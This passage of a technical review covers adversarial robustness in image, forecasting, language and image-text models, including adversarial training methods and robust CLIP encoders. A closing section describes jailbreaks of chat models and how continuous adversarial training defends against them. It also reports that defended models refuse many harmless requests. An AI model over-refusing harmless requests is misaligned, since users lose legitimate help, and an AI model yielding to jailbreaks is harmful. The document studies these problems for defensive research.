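| Naive forecast | 1.238 | 129.5 | 21 | 4 | 18 |

The naive forecast ranks fourth for robustness, far above iTransformer, although its average error with faults is over 50% higher than iTransformer's. Across all 21 models, the rank correlation between clean error and average error with faults is +0.05, while that between clean error and the average ratio of error with faults to clean error is −0.48.

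For each fault, Zhao and colleagues also compared the models' ranking by clean error with their ranking by faulted error. The two rankings had correlations of 0.93 and 0.95 for the mild faults, and 0.03 and 0.06 for the severe ones. Clean accuracy therefore predicted a model's rank well under mild faults but hardly at all under severe ones.

But some of the fragility is real. TimesFM and the two other models pretrained on large collections of time series also had the three largest absolute increases in error, while GRU's error barely changed. A model that follows recent history closely may forecast well when that history is accurate and badly when it is false. Novak and colleagues had warned against extending their findings to weather forecasting, because it is reasonable to expect stable outputs for images but not necessarily for forecasts.

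### Realistic changes and random noise

In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) offer an explanation of why some perturbations track test performance and others don't. They made pictures of the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts with a program that shifts, turns, stretches and slants each letter. Because they knew how the program worked, they could attack its settings instead of the pixels, for example by tilting an "A" until a network misread it. The resulting picture could still appear in the test set, so the mistake is an ordinary test error that the attack found by searching.

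Stutz and colleagues trained the same network design on 250 to 40,000 pictures. As test error fell, attacks on the settings used to generate the pictures succeeded less often, but the success rate of pixel attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 hardly changed. When they searched for the realistic picture closest to a pixel-attacked one, they almost always got the original back, because the attack had moved the picture at nearly a right angle to the set of realistic pictures. Clean test pictures don't vary in that direction, so clean test error gives little information about how a network responds to such changes.

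An attack with a large budget may succeed so often that its success rate doesn't distinguish good models from bad ones. Stutz and colleagues therefore also measured the average perturbation size on photographs of faces, and again found no clear relationship with test error. They object that Su and colleagues compared different designs, whereas training one design on more data improved its accuracy without making it less robust. Both results can be true, because changing the design and adding data are different ways to raise accuracy.

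Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, link adversarial examples to mistakes on randomly noisy pictures. A simple case shows how the two can be connected. Suppose the boundary between two classes is flat and lies at an ℓ2 distance d from a picture. If noise with standard deviation σ changes every pixel value, only the part of the noise that points towards the boundary matters. The probability of an error is then

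Φ(−d/σ)

where Φ is the normal distribution function. An error rate of 1% implies that d is 2.33σ. On a CIFAR picture the noise has a typical length of about 55σ, so the nearest error is about 24 times closer than a typical noisy copy. Reducing the error rate to one in a million moves the boundary only to 4.75σ.

The link between errors under noise and vulnerability to attacks depends on the boundary's shape. If the boundary were a sphere around the picture, the same 1% error rate would put the nearest error about 57σ away. Ford and colleagues nevertheless expect adversarial robustness and performance on corrupted pictures to improve together. The PRBench results give some support for this. Adversarial training kept correct predictions more stable under random changes than noise training did, but its clean accuracy was lower. A link between robustness to noise and robustness to attacks therefore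 does not imply that either is linked to clean performance.

### Which measurements give which sign

In the table, "positive" means that models which withstand the perturbation better also perform better on clean test data.

| Perturbation | Measure | Models compared | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny random changes | Jacobian norm | Networks that fit their training data | Positive |
| Blended training pictures | Gi-score | Competition networks | Positive in the examples, with widely varying strength |
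| Rotation or loss of colour | Effective invariance | 150 ImageNet models | Strongly positive |
| Realistic changes to letters | Attack success | One design, more data | Positive |
| Pixel attacks | Attack success | One design, more data | About zero |
| Pixel attacks | Smallest successful change | Six ImageNet models on the frontier | Negative |
| Mild forecasting faults | Final error | 21 forecasting models | Strongly positive |
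| Severe forecasting faults | Final error | 21 forecasting models | About zero |
| All forecasting faults | Relative degradation | 21 forecasting models | Negative |

The positive results come from studies that measured average sensitivity, used changes that resemble ordinary variation, or introduced faults too mild to change the models' ranking. None searched for worst-case changes to the pixels. High clean accuracy or stable predictions on rotated pictures are therefore poor evidence that an ordinary model can withstand an attack.

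## When adversarial training improves clean performance

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, but raises it in some settings. Goodfellow and colleagues' digit network was an early example. Later ones include ImageNet classifiers, language models trained on small datasets, and networks reused for a new task. In most of these cases, the researchers wanted better clean performance and used adversarial training as a regulariser, which discourages a model from fitting chance patterns in its training data.

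### Perturbed copies in place of missing data

Training on a perturbed image with its original label teaches the model that the change doesn't matter. A large training set may teach this without perturbed images. In a small one, some pixels correlate with the labels by chance, and adversarial training penalises a model for relying on them.

Suppose the data have one strong feature, with a mean of 1 in one class and −1 in the other, and 1,000 weak features with means of 0.05 and −0.05. All have a standard deviation of 1. An ordinary linear learner weights each feature by its average in the training data, after flipping the sign of examples from the negative class. A robust learner with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 moves each average 0.5 closer to zero and ignores any feature whose average is within 0.5 of zero. The table shows both learners' approximate clean accuracy.

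| Training examples | Ordinary learner | Robust learner |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 68% | 75% |
| 100 | 83% | 84% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 84% |

With 20 examples, chance typically shifts each average by 0.22, over four times a weak feature's true mean, so ignoring most weak features helps. With 1,000 examples, the weak features together are very informative, but the robust learner still ignores them.

Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training raised clean accuracy when networks had few training examples, most clearly on MNIST. The benefit shrank as they added data, and with the full datasets the robust models were less accurate on clean images than standard ones. Including clean images in every training batch did not prevent this drop in accuracy. They suggest that MNIST benefited more because a good digit classifier has to ignore small pixel changes anyway, which matters less for CIFAR-10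 and Restricted ImageNet.

Raghunathan and colleagues found the opposite trend on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training raised clean error most when labelled data were scarce, as their regression theory allows, so having little data does not by itself guarantee a benefit. The two experiments also used different networks, so we can't tell which difference reversed the trend.

### AdvProp

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) found that adversarial training lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet, although earlier experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 had found no such loss. Xie, Tan and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2019), suspected that clean and perturbed images were interfering with each other in the network's batch normalisation layers.

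A batch normalisation layer subtracts the mean of a batch from each internal value, divides by the standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. If a value averages 2 on clean pictures and 3 on perturbed ones, an equal mixture has a mean of 2.5. Subtracting 2.5 leaves the clean values centred on −0.5 instead of zero. Xie and colleagues' method, AdvProp, gives each kind of picture its own normalisation layers:

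1. Attack a batch of clean pictures, using the network with its auxiliary normalisation layers.
2. Run the clean pictures through the main normalisation layers and the perturbed ones through the auxiliary layers.
3. Add the two losses and update the weights, which both kinds of picture share.
4. After training, discard the auxiliary layers.

The ℓ∞ budgets were small, from 1/255 to 4/255. AdvProp raised the ImageNet accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a large image network, from 84.5% to 85.2%, and of the larger B8 from 84.8% to 85.5%. The next table separates the effect of mixing in perturbed images from the effect of the extra normalisation layers, at a budget of 4/255.

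| Network | Ordinary training | Mixed training, shared normalisation | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 (small) | 77.3% | 76.2% | 77.1% |
| EfficientNet-B7 (large) | 84.5% | 85.1% | 85.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 73.5% | 77.1% |
| ResNet-200 | 79.3% | 77.9% | 80.1% |

For EfficientNet-B7, training on a mix of clean and adversarial images with shared normalisation layers provides 0.6 points of AdvProp's 0.7-point accuracy gain. For the ResNets, the same mix lowers accuracy, and accuracy improves only with separate normalisation layers. Xie and colleagues attribute the gain with shared layers to stronger networks and to smaller perturbation budgets than the 16/255 used in earlier ImageNet work. The budget also has to suit the network. AdvProp slightly lowers EfficientNet-B0's accuracy at 4/255 but raises it to 77.6% at 1/255.

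The separate layers helped more on difficult pictures. On ImageNet-A, a collection of hard, unaltered photographs, B7 scored 37.7% with ordinary training, 40.4% with mixed training and 44.7% with AdvProp. Its mean corruption error on ImageNet-C was 59.4 with ordinary training, 56.0 with mixed training and 52.9 with AdvProp.

These comparisons don't hold computation fixed. With a five-step attack, each AdvProp update takes about seven forward and backward passes instead of one. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reports that AdvProp loses much of its accuracy when it runs for fewer epochs to match the total computation of ordinary training.

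Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) later examined why separate layers help, in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*. They trained a ResNet-18 on equal shares of clean and perturbed CIFAR-10 pictures, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. They kept separate values for clean and perturbed pictures for only the means and standard deviations, or for only the learned scales and shifts. Either way, the network can run with its clean settings or its adversarial ones.

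| What is separate | Clean settings: clean accuracy | Clean settings: AutoAttack | Adversarial settings: clean accuracy | Adversarial settings: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Means and standard deviations | 89.22% | 42.95% | 85.49% | 42.96% |
| Scales and shifts | 94.74% | 0.04% | 81.86% | 44.63% |
| Both | 94.91% | 0.10% | 82.77% | 46.19% |

Separate scales and shifts account for nearly all of the high clean accuracy, which contradicts the explanation based on mismatched means. *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022) reached a similar conclusion with a vision transformer. Giving clean and adversarial images separate classification tokens, each a single learned input, was enough to raise ImageNet accuracy by 1.12 points to 83.76%.

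The last row of the table also shows that with the clean settings, which AdvProp keeps, an attack makes the network misclassify almost every picture, even though half its training pictures were adversarial. Xie and colleagues did not test their ImageNet models against attacks, so the direct evidence comes from this smaller network. Switching settings for each picture would give high accuracy on clean pictures and robustness on attacked ones, but *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) points out that pictures don't come labeled as clean or attacked.

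### Perturbing word embeddings

Adversarial training also improved the language models of 2019. Changing a word can change a sentence's meaning, so researchers instead perturbed the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model. A perturbed embedding usually matches no real word. The models had already learned from large collections of text, and the researchers used adversarial training only for fine-tuning, which adapts a model to a particular task.

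*FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) perturbs the embeddings with a few steps of PGD. It updates the model with the average of the parameter gradients from every step, whereas ordinary adversarial training uses only the gradient at the final perturbation. The averaging adds almost no computation because each step already requires a backward pass. On GLUE, a set of nine language tasks, FreeLB raised the overall score from 78.3 to 79.4 for BERT-base and from 88.5 to 88.8 for a group of larger RoBERTa models.

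*SMART* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2019) combines a penalty like the one in TRADES, applied to embeddings, with a method that limits how much each update can change the model's predictions on clean text. The table shows results for BERT-base on two tasks where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another.

| Fine-tuning | RTE (2,500 examples) | MNLI (393,000 examples) |
|---|---|---|
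| Ordinary | 63.5% | 84.5% |
| Update limit only | 70.8% | 84.8% |
| Adversarial penalty only | 71.2% | 85.4% |
| Both (SMART) | 71.2% | 85.6% |

The gain is seven times as large on the small task as on the large one, as the regularisation account predicts. But on the small task, limiting the updates works almost as well as the adversarial penalty, so most of the benefit there does not depend on perturbations. On the large task, the adversarial penalty provides most of the gain.

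Jiang, He and colleagues also varied the amount of training data for one task, SNLI, using a model already trained on several tasks. SMART added 0.6 points with 549 examples, 0.8 with 5,493, 0.3 with 54,936 and 0.1 with 549,367. The benefit nearly disappeared with the most data, whereas in Tsipras and colleagues' image experiments it became a loss.

Recent papers mostly use embedding perturbations to defend against attacks rather than to improve clean performance. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) uses them to make models resist harmful prompts, and *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) analyses why they help against attacks on the input. A 2026 survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, still says FreeLB improves generalisation in most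 settings, while *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that adversarial training can lower clean performance. The GLUE gains are therefore weak evidence about current models, which are far larger and learn from far more data. Outside language, a 2025 paper on bird sounds reports that adversarial training improves generalisation when recordings differ from the training data.

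### Robust models on new tasks

A robust network can perform worse than a standard one on its original task and still be a better starting point for another. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) adapted standard and robust ImageNet networks to 12 other image datasets. They retrained either only the last layer or the whole network, in both cases without adversarial attacks.

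A ResNet-50 adversarially trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 had 54.53% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 75.80% for the standard version. When both were given a new last layer for CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained model reached 93.68% accuracy on that dataset and the standard one reached 78.16%.

The main experiments used ℓ2 budgets from 0.01 to 5. Each cell below gives accuracy with a standard starting network, then with a robust one. The first two columns use the best network design and budget for each task, and the last column holds both fixed.

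| New task | Last layer only | Whole network | Whole network, DenseNet-161, budget 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.29%, 95.50% | 97.72%, 98.70% | 97.84%, 98.67% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.08%, 81.16% | 86.20%, 89.22% | 86.53%, 88.65% |
| Caltech-256 | 82.87%, 85.16% | 86.54%, 87.92% | 86.22%, 84.35% |
| Cars | 44.54%, 51.35% | 91.37%, 91.37% | 91.28%, 90.91% |
| Flowers | 91.83%, 92.05% | 97.13%, 96.94% | 97.93%, 95.77% |
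| Pets | 91.92%, 92.08% | 94.43%, 94.36% | 94.55%, 91.85% |

With only the last layer retrained, robust networks had higher average accuracy than standard networks on all 12 datasets, though some differences were tiny. With the whole network retrained, they did better on nine, equally well on one and slightly worse on two. Choosing among several perturbation budgets gave the robust networks more chances to score higher. Salman and colleagues reduced this advantage by choosing the budget with one set of random seeds and measuring accuracy with another.

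The choice of budget matters a lot. When it is fixed at 3 (last column), the robust network does better only on the two CIFAR datasets. The best budget was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but about a tenth as large for most other datasets. An ℓ2 change of 0.3, spread evenly over an ImageNet image, shifts each color value by only a fifth of a step on the 0–255 scale.

Image resolution may explain the difference. CIFAR pictures have to be enlarged to fit an ImageNet network, so they lack the fine detail that a robust network would miss. When Salman and colleagues shrank the pictures from all 12 datasets to CIFAR size and enlarged them again, the best budgets became similar to those for CIFAR.

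Accuracy on the original task still matters. Among six network designs trained at a budget of 3, those with higher ImageNet accuracy also did better on CIFAR-10 (R² = 0.97). Salman and colleagues therefore think that accuracy and robustness each improve transfer, even though training for one tends to reduce the other. Utrera and colleagues reached similar conclusions in a separate study the same year, but Shafahi and colleagues had reported in 2019 that standard ImageNet networks gave better clean accuracy on new tasks.

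### Whether the gains come with robustness

In most of these cases, the training only weakly discourages the model from using fragile but useful patterns, because the perturbation budgets are small or the model also learns directly from clean data. AdvProp and SMART both include a clean loss, and Salman and colleagues finished by training on clean images from the new task. This helps explain why clean performance can improve, but it also means that an improvement is not evidence of strong worst-case robustness.

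The tests of the language models were mild. Zhu and colleagues searched a small region around the embeddings of correctly classified sentences for the largest increase in loss. On CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical, the median increase was 0.00061 for an ordinary model and 0.00014 for FreeLB. A prediction can change only if the loss reaches about 0.69, so these perturbations were far too weak to change even the ordinary model's prediction on a typical sentence. Jiang, He and colleagues used a fixed set of difficult questions, on which SMART raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 53.7% to 57.1%. They did not search for changes that would cause errors in the model trained with SMART.

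Salman and colleagues measured clean performance on the transfer tasks, but not robustness. Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022) proved in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* that when only a linear last layer is new, the robustness of the features limits how much an attack can raise the loss. Some robustness can therefore carry over to new tasks, but the networks that transferred best to most datasets had little robustness to begin with.

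Goodfellow and colleagues' digit network is the clearest case of adversarial training improving both measures. The network performed better on clean data and became much harder to fool, at least with a one-step attack.

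## Language models and image-text models

A pixel value can change by a tiny amount, but a word can only become another word, and researchers have no agreed norm for the size of that change. A chat model's answer is also open-ended, so someone has to judge whether an attack succeeded. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) defines vulnerability in a way that is general enough for text as well as images:

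max d(f(x), f(x̃)) over every x̃ in C(x)

Here C(x) is the set of inputs the attacker may use in place of x, and d is a distance between two outputs. For an image classifier, C(x) is usually a small box around the image, and d can indicate whether the prediction changed. For text, researchers have to choose both C(x) and d.

### Word substitutions

Text has no natural norm for limiting the size of a perturbation, so Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, used a list of allowed substitutions instead. They gave each word up to eight similar words, such as "movies" for "films", and let the attacker replace any or all of the words in a text. A typical film review then had about 10³¹ allowed versions.

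Treating all similar words as the same word would make a model robust, but it would also erase differences in meaning. When Jia and colleagues linked each word to similar words, and those to words similar to them, 19,122 of 50,000 words ended up in one group that included both "good" and "bad". They therefore compared every substitution with the original text rather than with earlier substitutions.

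To prove robustness, Jia and colleagues computed the lowest and highest value that each number in the network could take when words were substituted. Suppose a classifier adds up one number per word and calls a review positive if the total is above zero. In the review "best films", "best" counts for 1.5 and its substitutes for at least 0.9, while "films" counts for 0.1 and its substitutes for at least −0.2. The total can't fall below 0.7, so no combination of substitutes can make the prediction negative. In a deep network these ranges may become too wide to prove anything, so they trained on a weighted mix of the clean loss and the highest loss the ranges allow.

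| Task and training | Clean accuracy | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, ordinary | 89% | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Film reviews, robust | 81% | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| Sentence pairs, ordinary | 83% | 40.5% | 2.3% |
| Sentence pairs, robust | 79% | 75.0% | 72.7% |

Training the film-review network on random substitutions gave only 35.2% accuracy under attack, so the difference between average and worst-case changes matters for text too. But the lost clean accuracy may have a different cause than in image networks. Robust CIFAR-10 networks fit their training pictures but generalize poorly, while the robust film-review network had only 86% clean accuracy on its own training reviews, and making it larger did not help. More data alone would therefore be less likely to close this gap. Some of the loss may also come from training against more substitutions than the test allowed, because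 Jia and colleagues filtered out unnatural sentences only in the test.

### Making CLIP robust

For models that take both pictures and text, the size of a perturbation to the picture can still be measured with a norm. The best-known of these models, CLIP, uses an image encoder to turn pictures into lists of numbers called embeddings, and a text encoder to do the same for captions. To classify a picture, it compares the picture's embedding with those of captions such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the caption with the most similar embedding. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no training pictures for the new classes.

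TeCoA, the earlier of two common methods for making CLIP robust, adversarially trains the image encoder on ImageNet, using the class names as captions. This can distort the embeddings of everything that isn't an ImageNet class. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, proposed FARE, which uses no labels or captions. It minimises

max ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖² over every allowed δ

where φ is the new image encoder and φ₀ the original one. The aim is for every perturbed picture to get the embedding that the original encoder gave the clean picture.

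Schlarmann and colleagues proved that a small distance between two image embeddings limits how much their similarity to any caption can differ. If the original embedding has length 10 and the new one is 0.1 away, each similarity changes by at most 0.02, so a picture that matched "dog" with 0.30 and "cat" with 0.25 would still be classified as a dog. An encoder with a FARE loss of zero would therefore be robust and keep all of CLIP's clean accuracy. Real encoders don't reach a loss of zero, as the next table shows.

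| Image encoder | ImageNet, clean | 13 other datasets, clean | Others, attacked at 2/255 | Others, attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 74.9% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 80.2% | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 74.2% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 75.2% | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 70.4% | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

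At the larger perturbation budget, TeCoA loses 18.9 points of clean accuracy on the other datasets and FARE loses 12.0. TeCoA was trained on ImageNet labels and CLIP was not, which is the only reason TeCoA seems to improve clean accuracy on ImageNet. Testing only on the training dataset would miss most of the accuracy loss.

Schlarmann and colleagues also put these encoders into LLaVA, a chat model that uses CLIP to process images, without retraining the rest of the model. Attacks meant to make LLaVA repeat a chosen sentence succeeded in all 150 attempts with the original CLIP and in none with the encoders trained at 4/255. Attacks meant only to make its answers worse were still effective. With FARE, they lowered LLaVA's average score on four captioning and question-answering tasks from 65.0 on clean pictures to 26.3, compared with a drop from 76.2 to 1.0 with the original CLIP. The robust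 encoders also made LLaVA more likely to describe objects that weren't there.

### Newer methods for image-text models

More recent methods lose less clean accuracy. Cui, Guan and Zhang (2026), in *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, point out that FARE penalises every change in an embedding equally, even those that hardly affect how well it matches any caption. Methods such as AGFT instead preserve CLIP's predictions, but only for the captions used in training. Cui and colleagues' method, TRAG, slightly varies the words of known captions and measures the directions in which the text embeddings move. It then penalises changes to the image embedding most heavily in those directions.

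The table gives average accuracy on 16 datasets for a smaller version of CLIP, which has 65.60% clean accuracy. Each cell shows clean accuracy, then accuracy under an attack with the same budget as in training.

| Method | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 56.31%, 38.43% | 49.20%, 26.33% | 37.45%, 13.95% |
| FARE | 61.90%, 38.66% | 57.09%, 29.34% | 47.74%, 17.88% |
| AGFT | 60.94%, 43.18% | 56.35%, 33.60% | 48.97%, 21.41% |
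| TRAG | 63.66%, 44.39% | 59.60%, 35.09% | 54.55%, 22.18% |

TRAG does best on both measures at every budget, but its clean accuracy still falls as the budget grows, as it does in ordinary image classifiers. The averages include ImageNet, the training dataset, where TRAG gains 9.3 points over CLIP. Without ImageNet, TRAG's average loss at 2/255 is 7.0 points instead of 6.0.

*What Makes VLMs Robust?* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller loss. Nie and colleagues replaced the layers of a standard CLIP model one after another with those of a FARE model. On Caltech-256, replacing only the first layer raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 55.0%, and also replacing the first attention layer raised it to 80.7%. Replacing deeper layers added little on Caltech-256, and on datasets unlike ImageNet it lowered accuracy both on clean images and under attack. They concluded that most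 of the robustness comes from the early layers, which blur fine detail and respond in almost the same way to every picture.

Nie and colleagues' method, R-Adapt⁺, imitates this without changing CLIP's weights. It blurs the picture slightly and replaces 80% of the first attention layer's output with a fixed set of numbers learned from 2,000 pictures. Average clean accuracy on 16 datasets falls from 69.8% to 67.0%, and they report 57.2% accuracy under attack at 4/255.

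The clean result is credible, since most of the network is unchanged, but the robust one is probably too high. In the same tests, FARE's accuracy drops only from 56.2% to 52.8% under attack, while in Schlarmann and colleagues' tests it drops from 61.1% to 32.4%. The difference in datasets is unlikely to explain so large a gap. On the one dataset of indoor and outdoor scenes that both 2026 papers use, Nie and colleagues' FARE model loses 1.6 points at 4/255, while Cui and colleagues' smaller FARE model loses 33.5 points at 2/255. Two of the attacks on R-Adapt⁺ also cause no more errors at 4/255 than at 2/255, a warning sign of gradient masking. One of these two attacks leaves even the undefended CLIP with 27.7% accuracy, although another attack reduces it to zero.

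### Training chat models against attacks

Most robustness research on chat models concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give harmful answers its developers trained it to refuse. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that jailbreaks make robustness harder to define and measure. The attacker may write anything, so there is no perturbation budget. Automated searches for attacks work poorly on text, and people still find stronger ones. Researchers usually use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and many of these models count any answer that isn't a refusal as harmful.

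Robustness estimates from attacks on image classifiers can only be too high, but an unreliable judge can make the estimate for a chat model either too high or too low.

Training on real jailbreaks is slow, because each one takes a long search. Xhonneux (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, instead perturbs the embeddings of a harmful request, as earlier researchers did to improve clean performance. The method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), works like this:

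1. Take a harmful request, a harmful answer and a safe one.
2. Use PGD to move each word's embedding by up to ε in the direction that makes the harmful answer more likely.
3. Train the model to prefer the safe answer despite this change.
4. Also train it to give good answers to ordinary requests.

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) applies the same idea to the model's internal representations, and *MixAT* (2025) combines perturbed embeddings with reworded prompts. It isn't obvious that training on perturbed embeddings protects against attacks made of real words, but *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* proves for a simplified model that an upper bound on the error under input attacks falls as training allows larger embedding perturbations.

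For image classifiers, robust error equals clean error plus boundary error. This equation does not apply to chat models, because jailbreak tests use harmful requests and clean tests use harmless ones. A chat model that refuses every request would be perfectly robust to jailbreaks but useless, and only the fourth step of CAT discourages refusing everything.

### Three ways to measure the clean cost

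Scores on knowledge tests usually drop almost not at all after adversarial training. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues trained four open chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and on 40 simple harmless requests. Their addition, WARDEN, gives more weight to the training examples with the highest adversarial loss. At one setting, two examples with losses of 1 and 2 get 27% and 73% of the weight instead of 50% each. CAPO, in the table, is a version of CAT that doesn't need ordinary requests.

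| Model and training | Average attack success | MMLU | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 85.6% | 59.1% | 100% |
| CAPO | 22.6% | 58.2% | 97.5% |
| CAPO with WARDEN | 12.1% | 56.5% | 47.5% |
| MixAT with WARDEN | 0% | 57.4% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 5.0% | 64.9% | 100% |
| CAT with WARDEN | 0% | 63.6% | 65% |
| MixAT with WARDEN | 1.3% | 63.5% | 100% |

Adding WARDEN to CAPO halves Zephyr's score on harmless requests but lowers its MMLU score by less than two points. A model can evidently keep its knowledge and still fail to answer such requests. The MixAT rows show that this failure is avoidable, at least for simple requests. The tests used only 40 harmful prompts, so an attack that fails on all of them could still succeed on about 7% of similar ones. Averaging over attacks also hides the worst case. Attacks on one CAT model succeed 11.25% of the time on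 average, but the strongest succeeds 30% of the time.

Answer quality can fall much further than knowledge scores do. In the paper on in-context learning theory, a judge model compared each model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, and a win rate of 50% means equal quality. The next table shows these win rates and the average success rate of six attacks, before and after CAT.

| Model | Win rate | Attack success |
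|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 76.9% → 36.7% | 60.1% → 7.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 91.0% → 15.8% | 59.8% → 4.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 86.7% → 67.5% | 21.2% → 12.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.0% → 45.7% | 20.5% → 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.1% → 77.1% | 53.8% → 12.5% |
| Gemma-2B | 64.0% → 41.8% | 21.7% → 6.1% |

Mistral-7B loses 75 points on this measure. In experiments by Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, CAT lowered an earlier version's MMLU score by less than one point and left its score on harmless requests at 100%. The choice of measure may not explain the whole difference, because the model versions and training settings also differ, but MMLU is a multiple-choice exam and can't measure a decline in written answers.

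The same paper proposes ER-CAT, which also keeps the embedding matrix from stretching some directions much more than others. It raises Vicuna's win rate to 65.1% while attacks succeed only slightly more often, but on Llama-3.1-8B it does worse than CAT on both measures. ER-CAT put one-fifth as much weight on the adversarial loss as CAT did, which could account for some of Vicuna's improvement.

The third measure is how often a model refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. XSTest, a collection of such requests, includes 25 prompts with figurative language, such as violent words used in a harmless sense. *CHASE* (2026) describes an adversarially trained model that answered only 24% of these. The model had learned to treat the form of a request as a sign of danger, so it also tended to refuse fiction and role-play, which are common in real jailbreaks.

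Tests on ordinary questions can miss an increase in refusals caused by a defence. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), which studies chat models that write by removing noise from a whole passage, tested two defences that add protective text to the prompt. Both refused fewer than 1% of ordinary science, mathematics and coding questions, but they raised refusals on XSTest by 8.3 and 16.1 percentage points. A detector that combined scores for the prompt and the response caused a smaller increase, from 12.2% for the undefended model to 15.6%. This resembles the gain from combining two image classifiers, since a separate detector leaves the chat model unchanged.

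### Model size, reasoning and the image evidence

On CIFAR-10, more images, larger networks and longer training raised both clean and robust accuracy. The evidence that the same holds for language models is much weaker. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) found that, without safety training, larger models were not consistently more robust on classification tasks. Larger models needed fewer adversarial examples but more computation to become robust. Attackers gained more than defenders when both increased their computation, although the trend suggests that defenders could gain the advantage with much larger models.

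*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compared seven chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and found that size did not predict robustness. The models' ranking changed with the method of judging success. In the table above, size also doesn't predict how much CAT lowers performance on clean data. The 2-billion-parameter model lost 22 points of answer quality, while those with 7 or 8 billion lost between 14 and 75. All these models are far smaller than today's leading ones.

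These experiments varied model size and training but not how long a model reasons before answering. Longer reasoning might help a model recognise a disguised harmful request, or might give it more chances to find a reason to refuse a harmless one. Researchers could test this by varying one model's reasoning length and measuring jailbreaks, answer quality and refusals on XSTest at each length.

It is also unknown whether extra training data would reduce the drop in clean performance that comes with robustness in chat models, as it did in image classifiers. The equivalent of adding pictures would be adding harmless requests that look dangerous, paired with good answers. The proofs about image classifiers don't apply here, because they assume a perturbation budget and a correct label that stays the same, and a jailbreak has neither.
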